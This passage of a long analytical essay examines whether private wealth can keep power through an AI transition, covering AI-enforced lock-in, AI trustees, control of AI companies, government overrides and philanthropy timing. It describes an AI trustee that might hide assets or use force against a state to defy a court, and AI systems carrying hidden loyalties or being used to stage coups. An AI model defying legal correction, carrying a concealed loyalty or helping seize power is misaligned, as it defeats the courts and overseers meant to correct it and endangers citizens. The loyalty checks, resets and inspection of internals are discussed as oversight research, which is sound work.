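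Trammell and Ho describe an extreme substitute for the strike, in which each citizen owns some valuable equipment and has a switch to shut it down. They acknowledge that switches on critical infrastructure could be very dangerous, and offer the idea mainly to show how direct people's control over capital could be. Owners have little reason to install such switches voluntarily, so voters would have to demand them before they lost their leverage.

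## Whether AI could enforce a founder's wishes indefinitely

Citizens who won a public fund before they lost their leverage would still depend on later governments to honor it, just as the founder of a trust depends on later trustees and judges. AI might remove that dependence. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that an institution staffed by AI systems could pursue almost any set of goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim only that this would be technically feasible, and they say little about whether anyone would want to do it.

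### Preserving what the founder meant

Written instructions leave many questions unanswered after a founder dies. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a new technology, and nobody in 1789 could ask Hürrem whether her waqf should hire a money changer. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose storing a founder's values in a mind that can answer questions. This might be a digital copy of the founder's brain, if such copies become possible, or an AI that has spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founder.

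Keeping the stored mind unchanged is the easiest part. Computers store data as discrete symbols, so a machine can compare several copies and repair any that differ from the majority. If each copy independently has a 1 percent chance of an error in the same place, the majority is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time with three copies and 0.001 percent with five. A fire could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would keep copies on several continents.

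When a new question came up, the institution would start a fresh copy of the stored mind, explain the situation and ask for a ruling. The copy's values could not have drifted, because it would have had no experiences since the founder approved it. But it would have to learn about the present before it could judge, and the way someone explains a case can change the ruling. Finnveden and colleagues suggest briefing many copies separately, with the arguments in different orders, and letting them compare conclusions. If the rulings depend on the order, something other than the founder's values is affecting them.

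### Keeping the staff loyal

Other AI systems would carry out the rulings, and they would have to keep learning to do it well. People's values seem to be mixed up with their habits and knowledge. If the same is true of AI systems, learning might change their values. The institution could often reset them to a state it had already tested, and have copies with less exposure to the outside world approve their work. It could also test them in simulated crises and inspect their internal computations for signs of disloyalty. Finnveden and colleagues note that treating minds that can suffer this way might be a moral catastrophe.

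All of this requires solving the alignment problem, which is how to build AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. Error correction would preserve the wrong goals just as well as the right ones. Nobody has solved the alignment problem yet, but Finnveden and colleagues think solving an easier version would be enough. The AI would need only human-level abilities, and it could be slow and expensive to check, because an institution that dominated the world could stop everyone else from using faster, less reliable systems.

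A private foundation would have to compete with investors who skipped the checks on their AI's loyalty, and it could not stop them. If its precautions slowed the growth of its wealth by one percentage point a year relative to everyone else, its share of world wealth would fall by more than 60 percent in a century. A private founder therefore needs AI that is both loyal and competitive, which is a harder problem than a world government would face.

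### Defending the institution

Finnveden and colleagues' estimate that an institution could last millions of years assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create it and give it the means to defend itself. The institution would not need human soldiers, so it could not fall to a mutiny like the one in Petrograd. But it would have to stop other people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival of similar strength, and from settling space beyond its reach.

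In the most extreme version, the institution would assign one AI to watch each person. In 2022, chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. Watching eight billion people around the clock at that price would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times world output. Finnveden and colleagues expect computing to become far cheaper and the world far richer, so even this much surveillance would take only a small part of what the economy could produce. They also think much less would probably be enough.

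They are fairly sure that values could be stored and a dominant institution defended, and less sure about alignment and drift. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens, but they think the arguments firmly support only a probability of at least 20 percent.

Force matters so much because even small risks add up over such long periods. To have a 50% chance of lasting a million years, an institution must keep its yearly risk of destruction below about one in 1.4 million, and no private owner has ever been that safe from governments.

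### MacAskill's wider argument

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill, who proposed the convention on the intelligence explosion, imagines a dominant country, company or alliance that trains an AI to understand a constitution and gives it power over the army and police. The original AI would be reloaded from time to time to check that its successors still followed the constitution, as if Americans could ask Madison and Hamilton what they had meant. Two countries could similarly bind themselves to a treaty if each could inspect the other's military AI and confirm that it would obey it.

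MacAskill also expects new technology to weaken the ordinary causes of change. Leaders might live indefinitely, or fill their governments with copies of themselves. They could choose the preferences of the AI systems that will probably make up most of the population, and perhaps those of human children, so a dictator might face no rebels. People might also alter their own minds so that no argument could change certain beliefs.

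Settling space is the most direct way to make the influence of private wealth permanent. If star systems are much easier to defend than to capture, whoever receives them first could hold them indefinitely. An auction would favor the richest bidders at the time, who could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. MacAskill considers an auction, a race to claim systems, and a formal scheme for sharing them out, but doesn't predict an auction. The owner of a star system would control what happened there, but not necessarily in anyone else's system.

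A group that was secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It suggests that an early advantage could matter long before anyone had the means for permanent control, though the group would have to avoid serious mistakes at every stage.

MacAskill isn't confident that these developments will happen. In *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a short summary for Forethought, he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over one in three. He also expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. That is a fall of about 18 percent in the standard deviation, so even on his estimate most of the uncertainty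 would remain in 2100.

### An AI as trustee

Lawyers have started to discuss a much smaller version of this idea for family fortunes. Murphy (2025), in *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?*, describes how a settlor, the person who creates a trust, could have an AI trained on their emails, journals and answers to hypothetical questions. He gives the example of Beryl Buck, who left a fortune to help needy people in one California county. The fortune's value soared after she died, and the trustees wanted to help people elsewhere as well. The courts had to work out what she would have wanted, a question that an AI trained this way could have answered.

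An AI cannot legally be a trustee in most American states, because only people and certain organizations can. Ontario's law has the same effect, according to Hull & Hull's *Robo-Executor* (2026). Murphy would get around this by making a company the trustee and appointing a human manager whose contract requires them to follow the AI's directions. Many jurisdictions also let a trust name an outside director who instructs the trustee. FFI Practitioner's *The Fiduciary Vacuum* warns that such a director often owes no legal duty to the beneficiaries, while the trustee isn't liable for following their instructions. If the director relied on an AI, there might be nobody to hold responsible for its mistakes. Brown (2025), in *Trusts & Trustees*, would confine AI to operational tasks because a trustee's main job is to exercise judgment.

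The law professor Lawrence Solum considered responsibility much earlier, in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992). He imagined programs that first advised trustees, then gave advice that trustees had to follow, and finally replaced them. He thought an AI could buy insurance against its mistakes, but nobody could jail it for theft. If it was incapable of stealing, though, there would be no need for deterrence.

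The threat of punishment makes human trustees obey a court that overrules the founder. A founder might therefore prefer an AI trustee that a judge cannot punish, which would give a government good reason to require a human trustee who can be jailed. Crawford (2026), in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, argues that the traditional rule requiring a trust to have identifiable beneficiaries was a way to make sure somebody could monitor the trustee. An AI that served as both the trustee and the best evidence of the founder's wishes would be hard to monitor.

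### When the charter conflicts with a later law

Suppose a foundation holds $10 billion and exists to promote one school of moral philosophy. Before she died, its founder trained an AI trustee on her views. Under the charter, the foundation can spend only 2 percent of its assets a year, so that the fund keeps growing. Then the legislature, worried about old fortunes, requires every foundation to spend 10 percent a year. If the investments earn 5 percent after inflation, the foundation would have about $44 billion after 50 years under the charter, and about $770 million under the law.

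The AI starts a fresh copy of the model of the founder and asks what she would want. She might have preferred to train as many philosophers as possible while the money lasted, or to fight the law. Human trustees would be guessing, and might choose whatever caused them the least trouble. If the model is accurate, the foundation's money has bought a faithful interpretation of her wishes. The money can also pay for lawyers and lobbyists, or for moving the foundation to another country before the law takes effect.

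Suppose the foundation loses in court, and its charter forbids it to comply with the ruling. The judge orders the human manager of the trustee company to make the payments or go to jail. If the manager refuses, the judge appoints a new trustee, and the foundation's bank takes instructions from them. The AI could keep running on a server abroad with an exact record of the founder's wishes, but it would have no money to spend. To keep the money, it would have to hide assets or use force against the state.

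A court might also ignore the AI's evidence about the founder. Cy pres lets a judge redirect a gift only if the founder had a general wish to support charity. The law professor Adam Hirsch points out in a 2025 review for Jotwell that the Uniform Trust Code, a model law for the states, presumes that wish. Heirs can try to prove otherwise for 21 years, but after that nobody can, so even a perfect copy of the founder saying she would rather the money went back to her family would make no difference.

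Tax authorities might object sooner. Murphy warns that if a settlor keeps too much control through the AI, the trust could become part of the settlor's taxable estate or lose its protection from creditors. The more closely the AI resembled the settlor, the stronger the argument that the settlor had kept control. Catanzaro (2024), in *Algorithmic Dead Hands*, already wants lawmakers to reconsider their weakening of the rule against perpetuities, because they did not foresee that software might carry out a dead person's wishes.

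### Promises that a government could not break

A founder would get dependable protection against the state only if the state bound itself. At present, no legislature can guarantee what its successors will do to a foundation. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that groups with different values could jointly design an AI to represent a compromise and give it the power to enforce it. A government might, for example, impose a one-time levy of 30 percent on every large fortune and have such an AI block any further levy. Owners might accept a high levy in return for that guarantee.

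Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the rich extended the vote because the poor would not believe a promise of future payments. If an AI could enforce the payments, the poor could believe the promise, and the rich could keep power for themselves. Ordinary people would then have an income but no say over anything the agreement left out. They would do better to have an AI protect their votes as well, if they still had enough leverage to demand it.

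The AI in such an agreement would need enough force to stop a future government, and only someone who already controlled a government could give it that force. A private owner could at most influence the terms.

### Why the founder's wishes might change or fail anyway

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson replied to an earlier version of MacAskill's argument from the 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He pointed out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely and still change their values, and that software doesn't die either but has to keep changing and deteriorates. He thought permanent values would require one power to take over the world. He could see that happening only if a single AI rapidly outgrew everyone else, which he doubted would happen. He also warned that a central authority strong enough to limit competition,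 even to leave time for moral reflection, might freeze the world's values.

Finnveden and colleagues agree that immortality is not enough, so they propose resets and checks. Hanson's point about software is harder for a private founder to answer. Programs stop working partly because everything around them changes, and he said in a podcast interview, *Software Rot & the Economics of Code*, that people usually end up throwing them away. A world government could slow change to suit its AI, or even halt technological progress, but a foundation would have to keep adapting its AI to other people's laws and technology, and each adaptation could change the values the founder gave it.

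Institutions with incompatible charters would also compete. A reader of MacAskill's summary asks whether natural selection would then decide which values survived. MacAskill argues in the longer essay that strong defenses could preserve a balance of power, with each side keeping what it had. Finnveden and colleagues add that selection would be weak if AI systems pursued every goal equally well. But a foundation with an expensive goal, such as running hospitals, would still shrink relative to one that only accumulates wealth.

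Mistakes in the original specification would last as long as the rest of it. Emails and journals record only what the founder wrote, often for a particular reader, and a model would have to guess what they left out. The founder might also have been wrong. A faithful AI trustee at Girard College would have gone on defending the exclusion of Black boys. Finnveden and colleagues point out that even an incoherent set of values could remain stable if the institution refused to consider the arguments against it.

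Many founders would not want their wishes enforced indefinitely. Finnveden and colleagues think it possible that almost nobody would build a permanent institution whose goal they could not later change. Donors change their minds, as Sam Altman did about a universal basic income. Someone who expected to live for centuries would have even more reason to keep control, although founders often have to give up control for a trust to get tax advantages and protection from creditors.

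A founder could instead design an institution that changes only in approved ways, such as by a vote of the beneficiaries or after long reflection by the stored mind. The institution could then correct some mistakes, but people who wanted the money spent differently would try to influence the voters or the information that reached the stored mind.

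## Who decides the transition: states, AI developers, compute holders or private wealth

A private owner who wanted to bind a future government would need help from someone with more direct power. Governments have that power, and AI developers and the owners of the data centers AI runs on may have it too. These groups overlap, though their powers differ. Google, for example, develops models, rents computing capacity to rival developers and has two founders who are among the richest people in the world.

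| | What they can do directly | What they depend on |
|---|---|---|
| States | Tax, seize, license, block exports, use force | Officials and soldiers who obey, and companies that supply AI |
| AI developers | Decide how models behave and who may use them | Compute, cash and legal permission |
| Compute holders | Grant or refuse capacity | Chips, electricity and export licenses |
| Private owners | Fund people and causes, vote shares, sell up or leave | Partners who will take the money, and courts that recognize ownership |

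A government can send police to a data center, and a developer can close a customer's account in minutes. Private owners act more slowly and need willing partners. A political donor needs a candidate, and a shareholder usually needs other people's votes. Threatening to leave helped the rich in California, but it works less well against a national government. The United States, for example, taxes its citizens wherever they live and can tax the unrealized gains of wealthy people who give up their citizenship.

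### Shares and votes

Anthropic sold investors a large stake but very little control when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised more than $107 billion, including private placements, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). About $81 billion of this came from selling 980 million shares at $83 each. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) valued all outstanding shares at about $1.3 trillion at the day's closing price of $97.17. That implies about 13.4 billion shares, so the 980 million sold were roughly 7 percent of the company.

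Anthropic's new investors got a smaller percentage of the votes than of the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that a company belonging to the seven founders holds one special share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, while all the ordinary shares together carry 49.9 percent. The new investors own 7 percent of the company but have about 3.6 percent of the votes, or a little more, because some business partners hold shares that cannot vote. Someone who bought every ordinary share would still be outvoted by the founders, who own only about 10 percent of the company. Each founder has one vote on how to use the special share, so any four of them can decide.

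The Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than Anthropic's founders, elects and removes a majority of the company's directors. It is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust cannot dismiss CEO Dario Amodei directly. But it could presumably replace directors until the board was willing to do so. A rich outsider who wanted a say in how Anthropic's models behave would gain more from influencing the choice of one trustee than from buying a billion dollars' worth of shares.

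Investors do not seem to have minded. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reported that the shares opened 34 percent above the offer price, even though Anthropic had warned in its filing that its decisions might conflict with investors' financial interests. Most people who buy shares want the returns and are content to leave the decisions to others.

Anthropic has also planned for its founders' departure. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have left and the special share no longer exists. An outsider who then won a majority of the votes would need several elections to replace all the shareholder-elected directors, and the trust would still choose the rest. Founders of waqfs tried to protect their wishes with similar rules, and Anthropic's rules, like theirs, depend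 on later trustees.

Some of the largest fortunes do come with control. SpaceX's listing concentrated power with Elon Musk. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta but has about 61 percent of its votes, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half of Alphabet's votes. These founders kept shares with extra votes when they sold stock to the public. An heir or a foundation with as much money could not buy that control unless the founders agreed to sell it.

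OpenAI separates money from control differently. When the company reorganized in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent of it and the OpenAI Foundation about 26 percent, but only the foundation appoints the directors.

Legal control can also fail. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman. The board had the authority to do this, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no vote. Within days more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which offered to hire them. The board took Altman back, and most of its members left. The employees had leverage because nobody else could do their work. If AI systems had done the research, the same board could probably have ignored them, and investors would have lost the employees as allies.

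### Contracts for computing capacity

A developer's suppliers may have more influence than its shareholders. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's cloud, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). A year later seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought the $26 billion of shares Anthropic placed privately, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

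These suppliers have little say through their shares, because the class Anthropic created for strategic partners carries no general votes. Their power comes from supplying chips and data centers that Anthropic cannot easily do without. But Anthropic buys capacity from several companies, which makes it harder for any one of them to dictate terms. A supplier that cut Anthropic off would also damage its own business, because Anthropic's commitments are so large. NDTV Profit put Anthropic's cloud liabilities at $750 billion, while the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $16 billion.

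Ending a contract is therefore a costly way for a supplier to influence a developer. Deciding who gets scarce capacity first is cheaper and would be hard for outsiders to detect, because the supplier can always blame a delay on a chip shortage. A private owner with shares in both companies cannot order either one to do this.

### The largest fortunes and the cost of compute

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. Not all of this spending is for AI, but it gives a sense of what it costs to own computing capacity on the scale of the leading companies.

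| Fortune | Size | How long it would cover the four companies' spending |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, June 2026 | $1.1 trillion | 18 months |
| Jensen Huang | about $200 billion | 101 days |
| OpenAI Foundation, end of 2025 | $167 billion | 84 days |
| Anthropic's seven founders together, at the offer price | nearly $150 billion | 76 days |
| An ordinary billionaire | $1 billion | 12 hours |

Even these figures overstate the fortunes, which are mostly shares in a few companies and would bring in much less if sold all at once. Together, the 3,028 billionaires *Forbes* counted in 2025 had $16.1 trillion, enough for 22 years of spending at the 2026 rate. But billionaires do not act as a group, as the votes on California's tax showed.

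Owners have much more influence over AI by controlling a company that spends other people's money than by spending their own. Alphabet planned to spend about $200 billion in 2026, roughly 2,000 times what Brin gave to defeat the California tax, and he and Page can elect the board that approves that spending.

Influence that comes from a job ends when the person leaves it. Huang had argued for selling American chips to China, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, agreed with him, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). By the middle of November 2026, Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after a personal scandal. People who resign can keep their shares, but he no longer ran the company whose chips governments wanted.

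### An accord without legal force

On 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, who prefers that term to "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies promised four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor and an independent board committee.

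Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that the one-page accord leaves legislation for later, suggesting only that it may make sense "over time". The government did not appoint an auditor or choose a common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company will choose and pay its own auditor. In early December the companies met officials and agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026 and to aim for their board committees to meet by the end of January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

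Six companies and a president agreed on the main federal response to AI's risks without a vote in Congress. This seems to be strong evidence of AI developers' power, though a government can tighten its rules faster than a company can build a data center elsewhere. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would make many of the same measures binding. Several states already require companies to report serious incidents, and Illinois requires safety audits.

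The accord also exposed the companies to a new antitrust risk. They agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and plaintiffs have already filed suits claiming that the companies coordinated to slow AI development. A court could treat cooperation on safety as a cartel unless Congress creates an exemption.

European regulators have powers that the White House has not sought. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order changes and in serious cases have the model withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's annual revenue were twice its first-half revenue, the largest fine would be about $1 billion, less than 0.1 percent of its market value. Losing European customers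 would cost far more. But the leading developers and most of the chips they use are outside the European Union, so the Commission can decide which models Europeans may buy but has much less influence over which models companies build.

### When governments override owners

Governments have recently become part-owners of chip companies, but ownership seems to give them less influence than their other powers do. In August 2025 the US government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using money that Intel was already due to receive under federal programs. It asked for no board seat and promised to vote with the directors on nearly everything. A few months later Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if the government received 25 percent of the proceeds. The government could demand this share without owning any Nvidia stock because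 Nvidia needed an export license.

The Dutch government went further with Nexperia, a company owned by China's Wingtech that makes simple chips for cars and other products, not AI. In September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law to take the power to block Nexperia's decisions. An Amsterdam court then suspended its chief executive, who had founded Wingtech, and put nearly all the shares under an independent manager. Wingtech still owned Nexperia but could no longer run it. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers ran short of chips. In November the minister suspended his order, though the court's measures stayed in place. Wingtech's ownership had not prevented the Dutch intervention, but China's control of the factory made the Dutch government partly retreat.

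The clearest dispute over who sets the terms for an AI model was between Anthropic and the Defense Department. In February 2026 the department insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked much of these measures.

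Anthropic was able to refuse the most powerful military in the world, and nine months later investors valued the company at more than a trillion dollars. It could refuse partly because the Defense Department could buy from its competitors and a court was willing to hear the case. The government might have pressed harder if Claude had been the only model good enough for the department's needs. Anthropic's investors had no vote on the refusal.

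### Talks between the United States and China

Only governments can settle some questions about AI, such as whether software may launch a missile. Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Two months later, the two countries still had no working mechanism for warning each other about serious AI incidents and relied on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

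Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). Trump also announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details, KJZZ reported.

Meanwhile, the United States and China kept competing over compute. Three days before Bessent and Trump expected to meet Xi, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centers that Chinese companies rent. The United States and nine partners, among them Japan, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. Trump then said he would not let American companies build data centers abroad. It is unclear what law he would use,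 and Qatar and the Emirates have been hoping for data centers like these. If he enforced such a ban, owners of compute would lose much of their ability to play governments against each other, which is the main reason taxes on mobile capital have stayed low.

### AI-enabled coups

Owners, courts and companies can restrain a government only while it needs them, and a few people with very capable AI might not need them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine how a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and they do not list rich people who hold none of these positions.

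One argument starts from a government's need for obedient soldiers and officials, which the Petrograd mutiny showed. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government has to avoid harming the part of the population its soldiers and police come from. AI that surpassed human experts in planning, weapons development and hacking could remove the need for obedient soldiers and officials.

A small group could use AI to seize power in at least three ways. In one, officials replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only the person at the top. This could happen openly and look like an ordinary efficiency program, since every official would have an AI that followed instructions. In another, someone builds a hidden loyalty into AI systems that many institutions use. Armies or ministries could rely on these systems for years before the systems acted on that loyalty. In a third, which doesn't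 require disloyal AI, a few people get access to capabilities that nobody else has, perhaps because one project is far ahead of its rivals or because its leaders keep the best model for themselves.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) gives a concrete version of this last route, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model before anyone outside knows what it can do. Without oversight, they gradually start using it to gain power for themselves. Shareholders, customers and regulators would be judging the company by its older, public models.

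This theory is about systems that do not yet exist. A model capable of planning a coup might refuse to, armed forces might keep their weapons off any network an outsider could reach, and a government that discovered a plot early could cut the power to the data centers. But no single step in the theory has to be new. Officials have staged coups for centuries, and AI would only reduce the number of people who have to agree.

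The understanding between Trump and Xi would help less than it might seem to, because if one human has to approve each major operation, that human can be the commander-in-chief. The old safeguard was that thousands of people further down the chain of command could refuse, and neither the understanding nor the White House accord restores it. The accord's controls are mainly meant to catch models that go beyond their instructions, but a coup might use models that follow their instructions perfectly.

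Davidson and colleagues propose that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, check their models for hidden loyalties and share their best systems with several outside parties. They also propose that governments oversee the leading projects and buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers. Private money could pay for outside checks, and shareholders with real voting power could demand them.

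Money could also help someone seize power. In principle, a rich outsider could bribe an engineer to insert a hidden loyalty into an AI system, although the engineer could then betray or blackmail them. More plausibly, a head of state or an AI executive who was already planning a coup would want rich allies until it succeeded, and the new ruler would then decide how much of their wealth the allies could keep.

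### The argument that goals decide

People who expect one AI to outgrow all its rivals go further, arguing that it would allocate the world's resources according to whatever goal its builders had given it. The builders would probably choose a goal about making a good world, as most people would understand it, and would be unlikely to choose one that divided the future in proportion to people's present wealth. A billion dollars in an index fund would then give its owner little or no influence.

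Someone still has to decide what to do with the resources, and today that is usually whoever pays. Developers charge for access to their models and would probably charge for AGI too. As long as several companies sell AI to many customers, it will work mostly for the customers with the most money.

Both sides describe possible worlds, and they disagree mostly about how far ahead one system could get. There are also intermediate cases, because AI developers generally instruct their models to respect the law, which includes property rights. A dominant AI that followed this instruction would protect existing fortunes even if nobody had given it that goal. It would also respect a new law that taxed those fortunes away, so whoever could change the law would hold the real power.

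Wealth might also matter before the AI's goal is set. Developers need funding, and somebody appoints the trustees or directors who approve the document that shapes a developer's models. A donor could therefore influence the people who write the AI's instructions, even without any influence over the AI afterwards. This would help only people who backed the right developer in time, not those who simply owned farmland or government bonds.

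### When value moves to a new bottleneck

Another objection is that money will keep its power but may not stay with the same people. Once AI can do nearly all work, knowing how to build or run an AI system may be cheap, and value will move to whatever remains scarce, which could be chip factories, electricity or rare minerals. On this view, "capital" is too broad a category to be useful, because it includes both power plants and ice cream trucks, and only the power plants will be a bottleneck.

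Suppose a data center has one gigawatt of electricity and each chip needs one kilowatt, so it can run a million chips. If the owner buys a second million without more power, they sit idle. Chip prices fall, and the company that can supply another gigawatt can charge nearly the full value of what the idle chips would produce. If someone then builds plenty of power plants, the advantage moves again, perhaps to whoever owns the land or the transformers.

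Factories and power plants are capital, so owners as a class might lose nothing if one of these became the next bottleneck. But the owner of one asset could lose nearly everything while the owner of another got much richer. Someone who held a little of every asset would avoid that risk, but would never own enough of any bottleneck to decide who could use it. An investor who wanted control would have to guess the next bottleneck correctly and buy it early.

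The same change could divide the rich politically. Walmart, Google and Meta benefit when ordinary people have money to spend, because Walmart sells to them and Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertisers who want to reach them. A company that sells chips to data centers, or power to chip factories, might do well even if most people had very little. Owners of the consumer companies would have a reason to support public payments, and the owners of chip factories might have to pay the taxes that fund them. Some people own both, which would blur the division, and so far the big consumer companies are also among the largest buyers of chips.

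States are in a strong position wherever the bottleneck appears. They grant permits for power plants and mines, control the land around them and decide what may cross a border. They do not have to guess which asset will be scarce, because they can tax or license it after it becomes valuable.

### Speed, number of developers and the rule of law

Private wealth is likely to matter most in a slow transition with many competing developers and independent courts, and least if one project pulls ahead within months in a country whose government can ignore the courts.

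The speed of the transition matters because money takes time to become influence. A donor has to wait two years for the next congressional election and perhaps thirty for a legal movement to succeed, whereas a president or an AI executive can act the same day. A fast transition could also widen an existing lead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a group that is ahead of everyone else on the same growth curve. If growth is exponential, a one-year lead gives the group a constant percentage advantage, but if the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, that advantage grows.

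For example, suppose that the size of an economy is 1 divided by the number of years left until its growth curve becomes vertical. A leader with nine years left has an economy of size 1/9, and a follower one year behind has one of size 1/10, so the leader's is 11 percent larger. Eight years later the leader's size is 1 and the follower's is 1/2, so the leader's is twice as large. Six months after that it is three times as large. No real economy could follow this curve to the end, but following even part of it would shrink the share of the world's wealth held outside the leading group, whatever the owners of that wealth did.

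A leading company could also make its advantage permanent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that it might file patents on an enormous scale, or use its temporary influence to shape national and international rules. Its investors would benefit, though they might have no say in these decisions.

The more AI developers there are, the more easily a rich person can find one who will cooperate. Suppose that person wants an AI to run a campaign, and each developer independently has an 80 percent chance of refusing. The chance of finding a willing developer is 20 percent if there is only one, about 49 percent if there are three (1 − 0.8³), and about 89 percent if there are ten.

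That calculation fails if the developers decide together. Six of the leading American companies now meet regularly to agree on standards. If they all adopted the same rule against a particular kind of campaign, the owner's chance would be 20 percent no matter how many had signed. A lawsuit that broke up their cooperation would make private money more powerful, probably unintentionally. Models that anyone can download would also weaken a shared refusal, but their users would still need computing capacity from someone.

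If there are very few AI developers, they may become hard to tell apart from the state. Carvalho describes a scenario in which governments exempt AI companies from ordinary regulation to win a geopolitical race, the companies buy up other industries, and security concerns then turn them into partnerships with the state. Such a company could harm a disfavored firm or country by refusing it access to AI. He notes that this depends on how hard it is for rivals to catch up with the leading models. Shareholders might get very rich, but only as long as they stayed on good terms with the officials and executives who ran the partnership.

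Independent courts protect owners from governments and also protect companies that refuse an owner's request. Without them, an owner's wealth depends on the government's favor. In October 2020 Jack Ma, who controlled the Chinese payments company Ant Group, publicly criticized financial regulators. Days later they stopped Ant's listing, which would have raised about $37 billion, a record at the time. In 2023 Ma gave up control and his share of the votes fell from more than half to about 6 percent, though he remained a billionaire.

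## Whether to spend money before, during or after the transition

Turning money into influence takes years, and a fast transition may not allow that much time. Rich donors who want to affect the outcome therefore have to choose how much to spend now and how much to keep invested. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a July 2026 Forethought podcast episode about their unfinished research, William MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that large donors should invest now and give most of their money during the intelligence explosion, when AI would be rapidly improving AI.

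Manifund, which runs a website where people fund charitable projects, many of them in AI safety, followed in August with *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. Its staff had seen a draft in which MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give 5 percent of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. They thought the figure should be 30 to 50 percent. Forethought had shown the draft to only a few people, so 5 percent may not be MacAskill's final figure.

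Spread over the three and a half years to the end of 2029, 5 percent is about 1.5 percent a year, which is close to what rich people already give. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich says that even in earlier waves of philanthropy the wealthy gave away about 1 to 1.5 percent a year. MacAskill's plan differs from ordinary slow giving only if the donor does spend the rest when the time comes.

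### The case for waiting

MacAskill and Davidson think a philanthropist who takes AGI seriously should expect investment returns of perhaps 10 to 100 times, because the market does not seem to have priced in what AI will do. Over five years, that would be a return of 58 to 151 percent a year.

A reader of Manifund's essay doubted that anyone could count on such returns. If they were easy to get, he wrote, the donors should start a rival to the trading firm Jane Street. Manifund replied that Anthropic and Nvidia had been obvious investments to people who expected AGI, and had done very well. The reader, who owns such shares himself, answered that if everyone could see that Nvidia would keep rising, more people would already have bought it. He is right that past gains don't show that donors can count on future ones, since a donor who buys in 2026 pays a price that already includes much of what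 the early investors foresaw.

The second reason for waiting is that AI workers would remove the limit on hiring. The Intelligence Curse gives the same reason for money's growing power. MacAskill and Davidson would use AI researchers to speed up fields that make the transition safer or better thought out, such as biodefense, information security and population ethics.

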